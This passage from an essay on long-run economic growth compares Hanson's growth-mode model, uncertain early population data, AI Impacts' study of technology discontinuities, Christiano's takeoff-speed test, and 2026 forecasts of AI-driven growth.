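Part of the gap comes from DeLong's allowance for new products, which added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in the data Hanson fitted. A fair comparison adds the same amount to growth since 2000. The table also includes a smooth hyperbola with the values Roodman estimated from data up to 2000, ignoring shocks and depreciation.

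| | Growth from 2000 to 2019 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| World product | 2.0-fold | 3.7% |
| World product with DeLong's allowance | 2.3-fold | 4.4% |
| Hanson's plain sum of four modes | 2.4-fold | 4.6% |
| Hanson's CES version | 2.7-fold | 5.4% |
| Hyperbola reaching infinity in 2031 | 4.9-fold | 8.8% |

The hyperbola is by far the least accurate, although Roodman's full model gives a wide range of outcomes around any such curve. Hanson's CES version also overpredicts growth by about one percentage point a year, even with the allowance, while the plain sum is close. Hanson preferred the CES version partly because he could not explain the plain sum's 58-year mode, but the plain sum did better on both the twentieth century and the years after 2000.

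Hanson's forecast that the next mode will have a doubling time of one or two weeks relies on the CES version's 6.3-year doubling time. Growth since 2000 shows no sign of approaching that rate. A constant industrial growth rate fits these years better, but it is equally compatible with a series of modes and with a single break. Davidson's explanation of falling birth rates also allows for a constant rate.

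### How much is known about early growth?

To tell a single break from a series of modes, we need to know how fast the economy grew before 1500, and there is very little evidence of this. Kremer took his earliest population figures from Deevey, who assumed that people had spread over more and more land and also lived more densely on it. In a preliminary paper, *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) argues that these assumptions build acceleration into the estimates. Deevey later described his treatment as "not very professional".

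Birchenall found no sign of hyperbolic growth in population data that end in 1500. Extending the trend in those data to 2000 gives a population of less than a billion. He fitted the whole series well with three constant growth rates: 0.0004 percent a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05 percent until 300 years ago, and 0.7 percent since. These look like Hanson's modes, but the second speed-up is only 14-fold, against Hanson's 144-fold. Much of the difference arises because Birchenall measured population, which leaves out the rise in income per head. The similar size of Hanson's speed-ups therefore depends partly on what he chose to measure.

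The two estimates that Hanson substituted for Deevey's have problems too. Roodman notes that the genetic estimate for two million BC is of the breeding population that modern people descend from, which may have been much smaller than the total population. The other estimate, half a million people around 750,000 BC, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss and appears to contain an arithmetic error. Weiss assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily supposed that the paper was wrong.

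Without Weiss's figure, Hanson has only one estimate from before 10,000 BC. A constant growth rate can fit any two points, so the data would not show that growth in the hunting era was steady.

Early income is uncertain as well. DeLong found that, from 1820 until about the Second World War, an extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per head. He used this relationship to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. His method therefore raises estimated output whenever population grows faster, which helps create a link between output and population growth. His estimates also show income per head rising between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall.

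Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, agreed that the data up to 1500 were very unreliable. He pointed out that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to change the apparent pattern of growth.

In the figures DeLong used, population doubles about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if 255 million people were alive in AD 1, rather than 170 million, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth would have slowed. That is a 50 percent change in the estimate, and Roodman adopted an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75 percent for that date.

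Christiano still favoured continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than three modes, and because in the better-documented period since 1500 growth rose over centuries instead of switching from one steady rate to another. He also argued that the idea of distinct revolutions comes from historical narratives that rest on much the same guesswork as the population figures. The gradual rise since 1500 counts against modes with sharp boundaries. Hanson's CES version can accommodate it, but only with an extra parameter.

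If more people produce more inventions, as Kremer proposes, farming should have started early where most people lived. Birchenall argues from genetic diversity that sub-Saharan Africa had the largest population before farming, yet farming began there later than in other regions. Genetic diversity is only indirect evidence of population size, since older populations are also more diverse. Africa's shortage of animals and plants suitable for domestication could also explain the delay.

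### Did the early transitions begin smoothly?

In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that archaeology could test his account. He expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, when farming was near full speed, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Many researchers had instead proposed a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Hanson quoted a news report that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. The report also described a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan, full of objects typical of much later sites.

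These discoveries push back the dates of particular skills, but they do not measure the growth of population or output. A slow start to farming would also conflict with Hanson's fitted curve, in which the transition from hunting is sharp and growth does not reach twice the hunting rate until about 7900 BC. If growth began to accelerate 100,000 years ago, the two transitions would be more alike than in the fit, and the power of 2.4 for farming would be much too high.

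Radiocarbon dates offer a more direct check, because the number of dated remains from a period roughly indicates how many people lived then. Christiano's summary of the data in Garfinkel's essay describes isolated periods of rapid growth between 10,000 BC and AD 1, with different turning points in different series. Regional bursts could still add up to a smooth acceleration worldwide, so they do not refute Hanson's prediction. Christiano also distrusted the method for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made, as they did when they adopted farming.

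### Why another acceleration remains possible

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote on Cold Takes that he thought his main conclusions would survive even if better data ruled out continuous acceleration. He reasoned that the modern era would still be much shorter than earlier eras and have much faster growth, and that if a new growth mode had arrived once, another might. But he thought the argument would be somewhat weaker, because there is no strong reason to expect the timing and size of jumps between modes to follow a pattern.

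Davidson makes a similar argument, which he calls the "ignorance story". In Roodman's data, growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Simply extending that sequence gives 30 percent within a few decades. Extending the record of the richest countries since 1900 gives growth of about 2 percent a year per person. Davidson puts some weight on both. He relies more on the recent record for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long record for later periods. He does not think 120 years of steady growth can rule out another rise without a good explanation of why growth rose before.

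Economists in the most recent survey he found were more confident that growth would stay slow. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that income per head would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and included no question specifically about explosive growth.

The early dates in Davidson's sequence come from the same doubtful population figures, but his argument depends only on the rise in growth around the industrial revolution, which Garfinkel also accepts. One acceleration is enough to show that growth rates can change greatly, but Hanson's estimate of a doubling time of one or two weeks requires several accelerations of similar size.

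## How a new growth mode differs from a jump in one technology

Hanson's forecast draws on only two or three transitions. People who argue about takeoff often look for a base rate in the history of individual technologies instead, which contains many more sudden changes. But a transition changes how fast the whole economy grows, while a technology discontinuity is a sudden jump in one technical measure, such as the height of the tallest building. The size of a discontinuity is measured by how many years of earlier progress it equals.

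### Jumps measured in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues expanded until 2020, examines 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers wanted to know how often progress in a technology jumps suddenly, as a starting point for judging how likely a jump is in AI. They used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public to find trends that seemed likely to contain a jump.

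They then compared each new value with the value expected from the earlier trend. Suppose a measure was 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of 100 or more large. They also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend, because noisy or patchy data can seem to jump when nothing unusual has happened.

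Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, but only ten events caused a jump that was both large and a clear break. Because the researchers picked trends where they expected jumps, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) also reports that large, clear jumps supplied about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

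Nuclear weapons were one of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The two AI trends in the study were much smoother. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. The best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

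| | Growth mode | Technology discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The growth rate of world product | The level of one technical measure |
| How to size the change | New growth rate divided by the old one | Years of earlier progress that arrive at once |
| Past cases | Two economic transitions, or three with the shift from brain growth | Ten large, clear events across 38 trends |
| What it suggests about AI | If AI starts a new mode, the economy may double every few weeks or months | Some measure of AI ability may leap, though most progress comes in smaller steps |

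Neither record gives the probability that AI will start a new growth mode. Hanson's series describes what happened after the few inventions that started one, and the AI Impacts study did not select or measure inventions by their economic effect.

### Either one can happen without the other

Nuclear weapons multiplied the power of explosives without noticeably changing economic growth. AI Impacts could not even establish that they made explosions cheaper. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson observed that no single technology had much visible effect on world product between 1950 and 2003, a period that includes the spread of computers.

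The industrial revolution raised the growth rate enormously, yet none of the ten events falls between the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, and the 1850s. This is only weak evidence that growth sped up without a large jump in any one technology, since the study did not cover steam engines or spinning machines. It did cover Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which many people credit with transforming the cotton industry. AI Impacts estimated that the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day made a jump equal to 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the data were poor, and American cotton production seems to have been rising just as fast before the gin.

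Jumps and changes in growth rate often occur together within a single technology. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had sharply changed speed at least once, and that in 14 of them a change of speed coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and progress afterwards averaged 5.7 degrees a year. A jump in some AI ability would therefore be a reason to expect faster progress in that ability, though not necessarily faster economic growth.

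Smooth progress can also cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they did not speed up Atlantic travel until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. In Hanson's explanation of how machines could change economic growth, the threshold is the point at which machines can do most human jobs.

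### Why machines that replace labour could be different

Hanson argues that most inventions don't change the growth rate because each improves only a small part of the economy. A tractor has thousands of parts, and each further improvement to one part helps the whole tractor less. By 2008, personal computers had been doubling in power per dollar every couple of years, but this made little noticeable difference to someone using one to write a letter.

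The same applies to whole industries. Manufacturing was then less than 10 percent of the American economy. If some invention made it free, and the people and resources it had used were equally productive elsewhere, total output would rise by about 11 percent, or a little over two years of growth at 4.7 percent. Growth would then return to its old rate.

Human labour is a much larger part of the economy than a single technology. Hanson estimated that wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and that much of the rest was an indirect payment for labour. Machines have replaced workers for centuries, but one task at a time, which usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of car designers.

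Hanson pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on high ground and machines as a rising sea. For a long time, the water covers only a little more land each year. But if many jobs need similar mental abilities, they form a wide plateau, and a small further rise floods it.

Once machines match people at most mental work, factories can produce labour. Hanson thought that building workers as needed, instead of raising and educating them, could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of these workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers. The argument does not require machines to become more intelligent than people or to improve themselves.

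### From 16 years to 18 months

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had already turned this reasoning into a model in 1998. Output depends on human labour, computers, other capital and the general level of technology. In steady growth, the model gives:

growth rate = (T + αH + γD) / (1 − β − γ)

T is the growth rate of general technology, H is the growth rate of the human population, and D is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on human labour, other capital and computers. Hanson set T at 1 percent and H at 1.5 percent, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes D about 34.7 percent.

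Before machines can replace people, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. The numerator is 0.0207 and the denominator is 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines take over labour's role, α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. The numerator is now 0.104 and the denominator is 0.23, so the economy grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

Most of this speed-up comes from labour getting cheaper as fast as computers do. The rest comes from the smaller denominator, because the economy can now reinvest its output in making workers.

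Hanson chose these values to be conservative, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising the weights by a fifth cut the doubling time to less than six months. If people kept some jobs, so that α was 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time rose to 27 months. In a variant where technology improves with experience, reducing α from 0.25 to 0.24 made growth accelerate without limit.

The main result is a tenfold speed-up, far less than the 60-fold to 250-fold speed-ups in Hanson's history. The resulting 18-month doubling time is about 34 times as long as the 2.3 weeks Hanson later derived from the switch to industry. Newer estimates are closer to the model's result than to Hanson's extrapolation. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI literally bananas*, supposes that the number of human-equivalent AI workers doubles every year. In a standard growth model, capital grows along with output, so output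 soon doubles about once a year too. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) also estimates roughly annual doubling, using data on what each industry buys from the others and assuming that labour is free. An economy that doubles every year would still grow about 15 times as fast as today's.

The 1998 paper also mentions an early forecast from Hanson's historical work, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. This has not happened. Hanson warned that the uncertainties were large, so missing the median date by a year or two is only slight evidence against the method.

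In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described an economry run by emulated human brains. He expected it to double about every month, mainly by adding workers and less through innovation. This era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. Hanson thought its gains would be less evenly shared than those of farming or industry, because most workers would be copies of about a thousand people. This is an exception to his earlier argument that each transition has favoured its pioneers less than the one before.

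### Does output double in four years before it doubles in one?

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He expected a slow takeoff because slightly weaker AI systems should be transforming the economy before the most powerful ones arrive. The post revisits some of Hanson's arguments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

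The table uses Hanson's formula for joining two modes to apply the test to his own scenario. It assumes a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a gradual power of 0.094, the same as in the industrial revolution. Months are counted back from the point at which the new mode equals the old one.

| Months before the two modes are equal | Old doubling time of 15 years | Old doubling time of 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|
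| First one-year doubling begins | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| First four-year doubling finishes | 24.5 | 30.4 |
| First one-year doubling finishes | 20.3 | 21.2 |
| Gap between the two finishes | 4.3 | 9.2 |

With today's doubling time of about 15 years, the four-year doubling finishes only about four months before the one-year doubling. If the four-year doubling only has to finish first, any economy that grows without interruption passes the test, because output that has doubled in the past year has more than doubled in the past four, and so must have completed a four-year doubling earlier.

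AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) uses a stricter version that requires the slower doubling to finish before the faster one begins. Hanson's scenario fails this version by nearly eight months, or by about three months if the old doubling time is 6.3 years. In the historical estimates, AI Impacts found only two periods that fail it, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC and the other between 4000 and 3000 BC. Both fall around the rise of farming, when the population figures are least reliable.

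A takeoff can involve the whole economy and still be very fast. In the 15-year case, output grows 12-fold in the year after its first one-year doubling and more than 900-fold in the year after that. The calculation does not require a sudden invention or a project that gets ahead of the rest.

A takeoff that passes the stricter test could also feel abrupt. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI output triples every year and simply adds to human output. AI output grows from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent in four years, which doubles the total. One year later it reaches 300 percent, and the total doubles again.

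When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the post in 2021, Yudkowsky objected to using output as the measure. He expected world output to stay on trend until AI suddenly ended the world. If he is right, growth figures would give no warning of a takeoff. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that regulation caused the rest of the delay, so better AI would not necessarily raise economic growth. He also doubted that an AI with 95 percent of the technology would have even a tenth of the effect, citing AlphaGo, which broke the trend in the game of Go with very little new technology.

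### AI progress and economic growth in 2026

AI abilities are now improving much faster than the economy is growing. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At this pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. World product grew by an average of 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying that AI is not yet visible in economy-wide figures.

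METR's trend covers one technology, and mostly software tasks. The time horizon it tracks also depends on how reliable the model has to be. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, but only 26 minutes at 80 percent. The horizon grew at a similar pace at both success rates, so a company that needs dependable work may get the same improvement later. Even then, a longer horizon doesn't measure how much the economy produces.

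In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI abilities are exploding but expect long delays before this affects output. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest that 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable. That would be a large increase for rich countries, but output would double every 14 to 18 years, about the same rate as in Hanson's industrial mode.

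Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a Journal of Economic Perspectives article, explains the delay by comparing the economy to a chain with weak links. Suppose every product takes one hour of work that machines can do and one hour that only a person can do. Even if the machines are free, each person can produce at most twice as much. Spread over 20 years, that doubling adds about 3.5 percent a year. If machines can do 99 percent of the work, output per person can rise at most a hundredfold, and if they can do all of it, labour no longer limits output.

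In Hanson's 1998 model, the jobs left to humans slow growth much less. When people keep some of the work, growth falls only from 45 percent to about 31 percent a year, because cheap machine labour can partly make up for scarce human labour. If the human tasks are weak links, machine labour cannot make up for the scarcity, and those tasks take up a growing share of the economy's spending. The forecast therefore depends as much on how well machines can substitute for people as on how capable the machines become. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, compared with the 2 percent annual growth in American income per head over the past 150 years.

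That record includes many technologies that changed daily life. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a passage listing electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, none of which seems to have changed the long-run American growth rate. Many of them also automated some research work. Growth might have slowed without them, in which case AI might be what keeps it at 2 percent.

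Korinek thinks that fully automating AI research could bring a "really significant growth explosion" in as little as three years. Davidson describes how this could happen. If AI systems can do research and other work as well as people, extra output can pay for more AI systems. That would restart the feedback loop between ideas and output that falling birth rates broke. Both arguments depend on nearly complete automation, and weak links can slow research as well as production, since an AI that designs experiments in seconds may still have to wait months for the results.

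Even optimistic forecasts are often far below Hanson's. Leam (2026), in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, reports that Anthropic's scenarios range from 2.4 percent growth a year to an "extreme" 15.4 percent, and objects that such studies rarely consider what people will want the extra productivity for. At 15.4 percent, output doubles in 4.8 years, which is too slow for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. Some people at AI companies expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite an Anthropic researcher who advises planning for annual doublings in the 2030s. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ more in their prior beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

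Ordinary growth today is weak evidence about whether a transition is near, because a new mode hardly affects total output at first. It is more useful to look, as Hanson suggests, for something small that already grows at the new pace. Korinek says AI production has, by some measures, been growing by more than 2,000 percent a year, which means it doubles in under three months.

But Hanson also warned that activities which grow much faster than the economy almost always slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them. When he wrote that, computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades without changing how fast the economy grew. To start a new growth mode, AI would have to keep growing far faster than the economy does today, even after becoming a large part of it.
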